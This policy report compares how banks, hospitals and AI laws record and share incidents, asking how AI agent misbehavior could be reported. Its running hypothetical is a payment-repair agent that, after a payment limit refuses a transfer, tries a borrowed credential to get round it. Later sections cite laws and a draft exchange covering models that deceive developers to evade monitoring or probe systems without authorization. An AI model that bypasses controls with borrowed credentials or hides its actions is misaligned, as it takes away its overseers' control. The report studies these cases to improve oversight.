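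For a bank with a ratio of 1, each additional euro of recorded loss raises the capital requirement by about 44 cents for the ten years that the loss stays in the calculation. A loss of €48,000 would add about €21,000. The bank keeps this money but has to raise it from shareholders, who usually expect a higher return than lenders. This gives the bank little reason to hide a botched payment, but somewhat more reason to dispute how a billion-euro settlement is classified. Sharing the record with ORX has no further effect on capital, because the formula uses only the bank's own data set.

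Countries can remove this effect by setting the multiplier to 1 for all their banks. ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* lists Australia and the EU as having done so, and the UK as doing so from January 2027. Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses, and India has decided to. In September 2024, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested that the US leave past losses out.

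The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority considers rare, severe losses poor predictors of other rare losses, and it thinks past losses become less informative as a bank's business changes. Both points would apply even more strongly to AI. A ten-year record of AI agents' failures would come mostly from models that nobody uses anymore.

The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, warned that switching off the multiplier would turn the capital requirement into a tax that grows with the size of the bank. Preventing losses would no longer lower a bank's requirement. But a bank would also have no reason to keep a loss out of its records in order to hold less capital, which arguably matters more if the aim is to learn from the records. Even where the multiplier is switched off, the Basel standard requires banks with a business indicator above €1 billion to publish their annual loss totals.

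### The payment-repair agent in the loss database

The payment-repair agent's attempt with a borrowed credential failed and cost the bank nothing, so there is no loss to record. Laycock excludes events with no measurable negative effect on a bank's profit and loss. Laycock also excludes internal costs such as overtime, so the half hour an employee spent on the payment the next morning wouldn't count either.

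Banks also leave out some payments that actually go astray. If a bank sends money to the wrong party, books the loss and recovers all of it within five business days, Laycock calls the event a "near miss" and the bank does not report it. If the bank recovers only €65,000 of a €100,000 overpayment within two days, it reports the remaining €35,000 as a loss. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted in May, similarly excludes losses from the data set if the bank fully recovers them within five working days.

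Now suppose that the payment system had accepted the borrowed credential and that the agent had also got the account number wrong. The €48,000 goes to a stranger, who spends it, and the bank reimburses its customer, a small company. Under the ORX categories of 2011, the main entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of occurrence | March 3 |
| Date of discovery | March 17, when the customer complains |
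| Date of accounting | April 2, when the bank books the reimbursement |
| Gross loss | €48,000 |
| Recoveries | None |
| Event type | Execution, delivery and process management |
| Business line | Commercial banking |
| Product | Cash management, payments and settlements |
| Country | Germany (other members see only the region) |

These entries don't show that an AI agent sent the payment. They omit the model and its version, the €10,000 limit, the first refusal and the borrowed credential. They would be the same if a clerk had mistyped the account number. The bank might describe the cause more fully in its own files, but in 2011 ORX asked members for causes only when a loss reached €10 million.

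If a person had got around the limit the way the agent did, it might have been easier to see. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines internal fraud to include acts intended to circumvent company policy, and its examples include unauthorized transactions that lose money. An employee who used a colleague's password to get past a payment limit could fit this definition. It is much less clear that software can be a party to fraud, or intend anything in the sense the rule requires, so the bank would probably record the agent's act as a process or system failure. The EU's new definition of internal fraud leaves out circumventing company policy, so under that definition even the employee's act might be recorded as a process failure.

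The loss can also be missing from the bank's records because someone else pays for it. If the hypothetical bank had outsourced its payment repairs and the supplier had covered the €48,000, the Basel standard would not treat it as the bank's loss. If a supplier compensates its customers promptly, fewer of its failures would therefore appear in the banks' records.

### Whether AI has a category yet

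The official categories of operational loss now briefly mention AI. The European Commission keeps the seven event types and divides them into 26 narrower ones. One of these, "model methodology", covers errors in a model's design or assumptions. According to its description, an error by an AI component could count as model risk. Another, "model implementation and use", covers a sound model that a bank installs wrongly or uses in the wrong context.

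Neither clearly fits the payment-repair agent. In banking, "model" usually means a quantitative method, such as a formula that scores loan applicants, but the agent's failure was an action, not a wrong number. The bank has to choose the single most relevant category, and it could easily choose "Processing/Execution", which covers ordinary transaction errors.

The EU regulation also defines labels, called attributes, and a loss can have more than one. Before the Commission adopted the regulation, experts hoped these labels would help banks track AI, according to WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*. The final list includes third-party risk, model risk and two kinds of technology risk, but not AI. A bank could search for losses with both the third-party and technology labels, but the results would include every failed cloud service as well as mistakes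 by the bank's agents.

ORX has taken a similar approach. Its *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) introduced more detailed event types, categories for causes, and flags for risks that cut across event types. When ORX announced the flags, it said they were needed for climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risk. Its public descriptions do not mention a flag for AI. The list of causes comes from ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020), which predates the use of language-model agents in banks.

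A flag would probably help. After the first round of data under the new scheme, ORX's *The power of a common language* reported that many important risks, such as third-party risk, become visible only through the finer categories and the flags. The obstacle may be that banks haven't agreed on how to classify AI risk. It entered Risk.net's 2026 poll of the industry's top operational risks in fifth place, but firms were split over whether to treat it as a separate risk or as a driver of other risks (*Top 10 op risks* (2026)). The second view seems more useful for learning about agents, because a flag can be added to any type of event.

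*Banks and Fed still stuck on cyber loss data sharing* describes how banks and regulators have struggled for two decades to share data on cyber losses because cyber events do not fit neatly into the Basel categories. For example, a cyberattack technically counts as external fraud.

ORX now runs a separate exchange for cyber events, and its records are closer to what someone investigating agents would want. They have more than 30 fields, including non-financial impacts, according to ORX's *Cyber event data exchange*. ORX's *Cyber Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2026) lists categories for who attacked, how they did it and which controls failed. Subscribers exchange the data on a "give to get" basis (ORX, 2026), and only those that have submitted events can see individual records.

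An event can apparently qualify without a booked loss, since some of the fields are non-financial. But ORX gives the full standard only to subscribers, and it is unclear from the public summary whether an attack that a control stopped would count. The fields are also designed for events with an attacker and a failed control, whereas in the original payment-repair case nobody was attacking the bank and both controls worked. The exchange is small, with a little over 500 events from at least 35 subscribers, although an exchange for agents might start at a similar size.

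Banks can also share lessons about AI without a database. In June 2026, for example, ORX (2026) published takeaways from an industry discussion of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and its implications for cyber risk. Banks can use such discussions to share details that don't fit a database's categories, but the discussions don't produce records that can be counted or searched later.

### What could carry over to agents

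The go-between is probably the part of ORX's design that would be most useful for AI. A developer who receives a report about an agent will nearly always have further questions, such as which version of the model was running or what the agent had read before it acted. A trusted firm in PwC's role could pass these questions to the bank without telling the developer which bank it was.

ORX's written standard, particularly its worked examples, would also be worth copying. Two banks could easily disagree about whether the payment-repair agent committed one violation or two, and having a shared rule matters more than having the perfect rule. ORX also has a category for industry loss events, which affect many firms at once. A similar category for agents could connect reports from forty banks about the same model version, if each report names the model.

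An exchange for agent incidents would need to change ORX's rule that only contributors get access. ORX's members are banks, insurers and asset managers, which suffer the losses and can act on what they learn. With agents, some of the most important readers would be developers and evaluators, who don't process payments and have no losses to contribute. If the exchange kept them out, banks would learn from one another to secure their credentials, but the model would still search for them. Developers could instead earn access by contributing other information, such as misbehavior found in their own logs or an account of what they changed after a report.

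An exchange for agents could not use the money threshold, because it would exclude every near miss. It would need a trigger based on what the agent did, such as trying to use a credential that the bank had not issued for the task. That could produce an enormous number of reports, so the exchange would need to limit them, perhaps by grouping repeated attempts with the same cause.

Without a loss, there is also no entry in the accounts to check the reports against. Even ORX has this problem with some errors, which reduce a bank's revenue without appearing as a separate item in its general ledger. Laycock accepts that members cannot be as certain that reports of these errors are complete. For agents, the nearest substitute for an accounting entry is the harness's log. An auditor could compare a bank's reports with the refused actions in the log, though this would miss any violation that no control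 refused.

ORX's schedule is too slow for reporting agent misbehavior. In 2012, members submitted their first-quarter losses between May 21 and June 1, so a loss booked in early January reached ORX almost five months later, and quality checks came after that. The delay hardly matters for a statistical model built on ten years of data. But on standard terms, an AI developer deletes its copy of an agent's run after about a month, and the bank might be using a newer AI model by the time a quarterly report arrived.

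ORX also collects each member's gross income so that banks can compare losses relative to the size of the business. Income is a poor measure of how much an agent has done, so an exchange for agents would need a count of runs or attempted actions instead. Even a good count would not remove the biases in pooled reports, which are covered in the later discussion of rates.

The capital incentive would be the hardest part to reproduce. No regulator offers a deployer a 25% discount for knowing how other companies' agents fail. A penalty modeled on the loss multiplier could discourage companies from recording incidents, because a bank has to account for a €48,000 loss but can choose not to record that its agent tried the wrong credential and failed.

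## How hospitals report device failures and safety events

ORX's members share their losses with one another, but a US hospital must report some device failures to the manufacturer. If an infusion pump may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital has to tell the pump's manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Hospitals have had this duty since November 1991, according to the Federal Register. They can also report safety problems in confidence to patient safety organizations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. Congress created both channels long before hospitals had AI agents.

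### The duty to tell the manufacturer

The device rule, 21 CFR Part 803, covers hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists who has to report what:

| Who reports | Event | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
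| Hospital | Summary of the year's reports | FDA | January 1 |
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm, or that FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |

Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *If I am a user facility, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a hospital must report a death once it has information "from any source" that "reasonably suggests" a device may have contributed, even if it has no proof.

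Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but they may do so voluntarily. A voluntary report can still have consequences, because manufacturers must keep a file of complaints, including spoken ones, and evaluate each to decide whether they must report it to FDA. They must also investigate the cause of any event they report.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to renew prescriptions and has told it never to change a dose. The agent doubles one, but a pharmacist notices before the patient takes the pills. If the software is a medical device, the hospital doesn't have to report this near miss, but the manufacturer must evaluate the complaint if the pharmacist calls to make one. If a repeat of the error would be likely to cause serious injury, the manufacturer must report it to FDA within 30 days.

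The manufacturer might still dispute that the device malfunctioned. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, and the hospital set the limit on doses, so the manufacturer could blame the hospital's instructions. The manufacturer may also have rented the model from a developer. Part 803 does not require it to pass the complaint on to that developer, so the report may not reach anyone who can retrain the model.

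### What enters the public database

FDA publishes the reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. MAUDE also contains voluntary reports from health professionals, patients and consumers, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*.

*Reporter's Occupation and Source of Adverse Device Event Reports*, an analysis of 7.8 million records from 1997 to 2018, found that manufacturers wrote 96.6% of them, so the public usually reads the manufacturer's version of events. Many of those reports presumably began with a call from a hospital or a patient, so the figure doesn't show what share of the problems hospitals noticed.

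Manufacturers' reports are often late. Everhart and colleagues examined about 4.4 million of them, filed between September 2019 and December 2022. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, 71% arrived within 30 days, 4.5% took up to 180 days and 9.1% took longer. The timing of the remaining 15% or so is unclear. Three manufacturers accounted for about half of the late reports (Healthcare Purchasing News, *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory*, 2025), so pressure on a few companies might fix much of the delay.

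Some reports contain very little information. In 2019, FDA said it had ended a program that let manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, but it continued to allow summaries through exemptions it never made public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study of these summaries. In 57% of them, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly listed only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

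FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System, a single system for all the products it regulates. FDA planned to move device reports there by the end of May 2026 and to publish them in real time. The move may have taken longer, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) still drew on MAUDE in August. Faster publication will help people who search the reports, but the new system does not change what companies have to submit, as Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out.

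### Events that nobody reports

A manufacturer can file a report only after someone reports the event to it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about device safety. About 45% said they had encountered an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% said they had ever reported one.

The two figures come from overlapping but different sets of surveys, and results varied greatly between surveys. The figures also count people rather than events, so they can't be used to work out the share of events that go unreported. Even so, most professionals who see a device harm someone probably never report it, and near misses are even less visible.

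### What the database shows about AI devices

FDA had cleared or approved 1,357 AI-enabled devices by December 2025 (Lunde, 2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Most are not agents, and they include monitors that interpret a patient's measurements and software that reads scans. But they are medicine's closest test of whether an old reporting system can work for AI.

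*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 MAUDE reports about such devices from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a blood glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes. The researchers could not tell whether these products were worse than others, more widely used, or made by companies that report more diligently, because MAUDE does not record how often anyone uses a device.

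The reports also lacked context. None gave the location of the event, 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, and 32% had no date. All three details were missing more often than in reports on medical devices in general. Location matters for AI because a model that works well on one hospital's patients can work badly on another's.

Even completed fields could be misleading. Two reports listed a death, but their descriptions gave no sign that the device was involved. In another case, a heart analysis missed a patient's disease. The company filed the event as an injury and later found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

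MAUDE is also poorly suited to errors that appear only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine software that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The software is clearly wrong, but nobody could call any single prediction a malfunction. Agent misbehavior is easier to report individually, since a single well-recorded event can show that an agent overstepped.

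*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked 903 AI-enabled devices against MAUDE and against safety notices from 18 European countries. Only 52 (about 6%) appeared in MAUDE. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those appeared in neither source. The study matched records by product and company name, so it may have missed some. If the figure is roughly right, about half of the recalls involved problems that the reports had not revealed.

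The study also suggests that hospitals can add useful evidence. A hospital usually knows more than the manufacturer about how its staff use a device. Of the 31 devices with a reported problem in how people used them, 12 had already been recalled or were later recalled, compared with 31 of the other 872. After adjusting for other factors, the study estimated that usage problems roughly tripled the rate of recall, although the range of plausible values just included no effect.

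FDA's reports are not designed to determine causes, so they cannot settle whether AI caused a harm. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* examined reports about TruDi, a navigation system for surgeons. Two people who had strokes sued, alleging that its AI contributed to their injuries. The system's current owner replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. A trace of what the system did might settle the dispute, if someone had kept one.

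### The protected pool

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created the second channel. It lets a hospital describe an event to a patient safety organization without giving the description to someone who may sue. The protected material, called patient safety work product, includes reports and analyses that the hospital prepares for the organization, the organization's analyses, and the hospital's internal deliberations about what to report. The material must have the potential to improve patient safety or the quality or outcomes of care.

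Medical records, bills and other original records are not work product, and neither is anything the hospital keeps separately for another purpose. Sending a copy to a patient safety organization does not change this. A hospital also cannot use the Act to avoid a report it must make to FDA.

Litigants generally cannot obtain work product or use it as evidence, and the people who hold it generally cannot disclose it. But a judge can allow its use in a criminal case under strict conditions, and a hospital can disclose it with the consent of every provider identified in it. A version that identifies no provider or patient can be shared more freely. Hospitals may also give work product about an FDA-regulated product to FDA, or to a company that must report to FDA about that product. The manufacturer of a medical device can therefore receive it, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually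 has no such reporting duty and would need another exception to receive it.

State courts have limited the protection for records that state law requires. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect the information in an incident report that state rules required. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). The hospital had placed its adverse incident reports in its patient safety system, but Florida law required the reports and gave patients a right to see them.

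These limits make it hard for a hospital to know in advance what it can keep private. If an agent overstepped, the harness's log would probably be an original record, while the hospital's analysis of why it happened could be work product. A patient's lawyer could then seek the log but not the analysis. The hospital could also send the log to the developer without breaching the Act, although health-privacy law would restrict what the hospital could include.

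Most of the evidence that hospitals learn from the pool is their own opinion. In a 2019 survey by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% said the organization's feedback had helped prevent further events. But hospitals that saw no benefit would be less likely to work with one, and the survey did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm.

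*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends that AI incident reporting combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

### Blinded reports about AI

The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry, have asked hospitals to report AI safety events through the confidential channel. Their guidance, announced on September 17, 2025, has seven parts, one of which covers "blinded" reporting, in which the recipient of a report shares its lesson without identifying the hospital (CHAI, 2025).

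Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* tells hospitals to treat an AI error that causes harm or a near miss like any other patient safety event. They should record it internally and, where appropriate, send de-identified details to a patient safety organization or a similar independent body. If the error involves a regulated device, they should also report it through FDA's channels. The guidance covers both administrative and clinical tools. Its examples of reportable events include unsafe recommendations and a sharp drop in performance after an update.

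A separate part, on monitoring, calls for hospitals to set up a way to report errors to vendors. CHAI also planned a Health AI Registry, which the National Law Review describes as a pool of blinded safety reports. The reports to vendors are important because a blinded report alone would give the vendor little to investigate.

Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) note in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the Joint Commission had not required hospitals to follow the guidance to be accredited, though courts might consider it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. They also doubt that small hospitals can afford to comply. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and among hospitals already using AI, only 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data.

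It is unclear how many hospitals now send blinded reports about AI. The best evidence of reporting comes from ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology. In November 2026 its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that ECRI had extended its network for reporting device problems to AI and had begun to receive reports (*ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI*, Health Data Management, 2026). ECRI also has an FDA contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals, and is looking for hospitals to take part.

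### Tools that neither channel covers

In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. These include administrative software and some software that advises clinicians, if a clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The exclusion does not cover software that analyzes medical images. Whether a tool is excluded depends on what it does, so the table gives only likely answers.

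| Tool | Medical device? | Must the hospital report serious harm to the maker? | Could a report be work product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads X-rays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that changes prescriptions by itself | Probably | If it is a device | Yes |
| Advice that a clinician can check | Often not | Only if it is a device | Yes |
| Scribe that drafts notes from a consultation | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, if the error could affect care |
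| Agent that corrects bills | No | No | Usually not |

The last row is the hospital version of the payment-repair agent. A billing agent that tries and fails to use another program's credential has not used a medical device or endangered a patient. The hospital would have no duty to report the attempt and probably no special protection if it did, even though the same model, with the same tendency, could be working in the pharmacy next door.

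FDA is reconsidering how to regulate generative AI in devices. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on subjects including monitoring after a product goes on sale. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output could do. Judging risk by independence would suit agents well. But the Chamber, which represents businesses, also wants FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device, so the framework would not cover the billing agent.

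### A duty to report or a protected pool

The device rule has the better route for getting a model changed, because it sends the report to a company that can alter the product and must investigate. Its weakness is that hospitals have to report only after somebody has died or suffered a serious injury. Extending the requirement to every blocked action could overwhelm manufacturers with reports, and MAUDE already holds many that contain almost no explanation.

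The protected pool is better at collecting near misses and candid explanations. It can also connect similar events at different hospitals, which no single hospital can do. But a patient safety organization mainly advises the hospitals that report to it, so, as with ORX, developers may not hear about the events.

A hospital can report the same event through both channels, sending the facts to the developer and keeping its discussion of staff mistakes in the protected system. This takes more work than filing one report, and a cautious lawyer might prefer to report only to the protected system.

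The complaint rule may be the most useful part of either design to copy for agents. The hospital only has to make a phone call, and the manufacturer must then evaluate the complaint. A similar rule for AI developers would require them to evaluate what deployers report, even when nobody has been hurt.

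## What laws and voluntary schemes now ask of deployers

A US medical device manufacturer must evaluate any complaint from a hospital. The closest equivalent for AI is in the EU's AI Act, but its duties on deployers do not begin until December 2027 and cover only certain uses. At the end of 2026, none of the main laws on AI or on banks' technology would require the hypothetical bank to report its agent's blocked payment to anyone.

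The table covers those laws, along with supervisory guidance and voluntary schemes. The last column assumes that the bank operates wherever each rule applies.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | To whom, by when | Does the model's developer hear? | What do deployers get back? | Must the bank report the blocked payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5), from December 2027 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Provider of the system and authorities; immediately for an incident, "without undue delay" for a risk | Only if it is also the system's provider | Nothing specified | No, payment repair is not a listed high-risk use |
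| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National authority; 15 days, or 10 for a death, or 2 for the widest harms | Only if it is the provider | Any corrective action | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Critical safety incident | State emergency office; 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | It writes the report | Anonymized yearly summary | No |
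| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer | Same as California | State office; 72 hours | It writes the report | Yearly public report | No |
| DORA, the EU's law on technology failures in finance | Bank or other financial firm | Major incident | Financial supervisor; 24 hours at most, then two fuller reports | No | Possible feedback, anonymized yearly summary | No |
| US 36-hour rule | Bank | Harmful incident that seriously disrupts the bank, or probably will | Main federal regulator; 36 hours | No | Suppliers must warn banks of long outages | No |
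| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Nobody | None | None | No | General principles | No, it leaves out agentic AI |
| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | Nobody, but examiners can ask | None | None | No | A view of what examiners look at | No |
| SAFE, a draft exchange for agent incidents | Members | Unauthorized access, breach of confidential data, continued probing, some near misses | The exchange; 4 business days | If it joins | Recommended controls, perhaps tests | Only if the bank joins and the near-miss rule covers it |
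| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | Nobody | None | None | No | Discussion among members | No |
| Sector information-sharing centers | Members, voluntarily | Cyber threats and attacks | Other members; no deadline | Not by design | Warnings from other members | No |
| Public incident databases | Anyone | News story or submission | The public; no deadline | If it looks | Searchable entries | No |

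### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring, education, policing or credit assessment. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires companies that use these systems to monitor them. If a company identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours.

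A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it to the national authority by the deadlines set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

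This is close to the American device rule, and the AI Act also covers some near misses. If a deployer has reason to think a high-risk system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the authority and the provider or distributor, whether or not anyone has been hurt. It must also stop using the system, so a company that depends on the system has a strong reason not to conclude that there is a risk.

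Suppose the hypothetical bank also has an agent that assesses loan applications, a use that the National Law Review lists as high-risk. The agent reads customers' health insurance records without permission and turns down people who are ill. This would probably be a serious incident because it involves discrimination. If the access controls had kept the agent out of the records, there would be no serious incident, but the bank might still have to report a risk and suspend the agent.

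Under the AI Act, a provider already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules has to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Taylor Wessing gives financial services as an example of a sector with such rules. A bank that provides a lending agent would still have to report discriminatory loans, but not damage to property.

Article 26 also treats a bank as having met its monitoring duty if it follows the internal-governance rules in financial law. The exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to report serious incidents presumably remains. It is less clear whether a bank must still pass on routine observations, since doing so is arguably part of monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72* doesn't settle this. It requires providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform, including data that deployers "may" provide.

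A bigger problem is that a deployer can also be the provider. The Act's definition of a provider, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, includes an organization that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name. The hypothetical bank wrote the harness for its payment-repair agent. If it built its lending agent the same way, it would probably be both provider and deployer. It would have to report a serious incident to the authority, but Article 26's duty to inform the provider would not require it to tell OpenAI or Anthropic, which trained the model.

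Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not cover that duty. A developer can report only the incidents it knows about, so it would still depend on the bank to volunteer the information.

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep theirs under the record-keeping rules in financial law. These logs would help any later investigation, and developers usually delete their own copies much sooner.

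Under the EU AI Act, providers may have to report serious incidents more than a year before deployers have to tell them about any. Amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed deployers' duties under Article 26 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay is limited to Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 26. The provider's reporting duty is in another chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as August 2, 2026. It is uncertain whether that duty can apply so early, because the rules that define a high-risk system are also in Chapter III.

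### California, New York and the Deployer Council

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most capable models, and neither requires anything of a bank that uses one. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues set out:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
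- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its RAISE Act covered only incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

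The deception clause shows that lawmakers are willing to require a report before anyone is hurt. But it covers only a model that deceives its developer, so it would not apply if an agent hid its actions from a bank's monitors, even if the bank had a complete trace. SB 53 also gives the public, including a bank's employees, a way to report critical safety incidents, but the blocked payment would be far too minor to count as one.

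The AI Deployer Council, an American group of companies that use AI, began on November 19, 2026, with seven members: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. Its adviser John Bailey objects that AI companies must report incidents to regulators but need not tell the businesses that use the models, even though those businesses still have to manage the risk (Mills 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*).

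The complaint is fair because, under SB 53, a developer could report that its model had deceived it, while a bank using that model for live payments might learn only what appeared in an anonymized summary months later. With prompt notice, the bank could at least reduce the agent's permissions while the developer investigated.

The council's complaint, though, is about getting information from developers. Mills does not mention any offer by the members to share what they see in their own agents. They could share this in exchange for the developers' information, much as ORX's members contribute data on their own losses in order to see everyone else's.

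The council also worries that the response to an incident could amount to a "kill switch" for a model that companies have built into critical systems. This might make deployers hesitate to report. A bank that reports worrying evidence about a model to the developer could, in a bad case, help get the model withdrawn from the bank's own payment operations.

### Banking rules

Banks already have to report serious technology failures, whether or not AI is involved. In the EU they do so under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes how financial firms report major incidents on standard templates. The first notice is due within four hours after the firm classifies an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm learns of the incident. A fuller report follows within 72 hours, and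 a final one about a month later.

Whether an incident is major depends on factors such as how many customers it affects, how long services are down and how much it costs, with a cost threshold of €100,000. The blocked payment falls far below this threshold. Even if the agent had sent the €48,000 to a stranger, that alone would not have made the incident major. DORA also lets firms voluntarily report significant cyber threats, but the term covers a bank's own payment software only on a loose reading.

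In the US, a 2021 rule from the federal banking agencies requires a bank to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that an incident is serious enough to report. The incident must have actually harmed an information system or its data, and must have materially disrupted, or be reasonably likely to materially disrupt, the bank's services or a major business line. The rule is meant to give regulators early warning of a bank in trouble, so it is reasonable that it does not cover a single failed login by an agent.

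The same rule requires suppliers to tell their bank customers about serious disruptions that last, or are likely to last, four hours or more. A bank may therefore learn quickly that a supplier's service is down, but the rule does not require the supplier to tell it that a working model has started to misuse credentials.

US supervisors have also issued non-binding guidance on model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced it in the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on April 17, replacing the agencies' 2011 guidance. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover the payment-repair agent. The agencies said they would soon ask for information about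 banks' use of AI, including agents.

On November 4, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", a term the OCC took from a September executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the framework's six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

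The first pillar is the most useful for the payment-repair case. A bank may write down what an agent is for, which data and systems it may access, what it may do and when a human must step in. An examiner could then check the agent's actions against that document. The framework also suggests that internal reports include incidents and "control exceptions", so the bank's managers might hear about the attempt.

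But the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no duty to notify the OCC. Morrison Foerster notes that notification duties in other laws or contracts could still apply. The framework also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. That may be sensible for supervision, but it will make agents' failures harder to count across banks.

Bank examiners may learn about some of these failures anyway. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now discuss AI in every routine bank examination, mostly to find out what banks are doing with it. An examiner who visits several banks could notice the same problem at each of them. But examiners' findings are generally confidential, and there is no established channel for passing them to the model's developer.

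### SAFE, the draft exchange for agent incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would suit the payment-repair agent better than any of these rules. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organizations, proposed it. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, which the Linux Foundation opened for comment on August 4 in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

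According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report an incident if an AI system did any of the following:

- accessed or exploited another organization's system without authorization
- breached confidential information
- continued to probe a live target after its operator suspected that the activity was unauthorized

Members would also report certain near misses. The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that a member must report an event even if it believed the environment was simulated. This rule would have covered the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, in which the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access.

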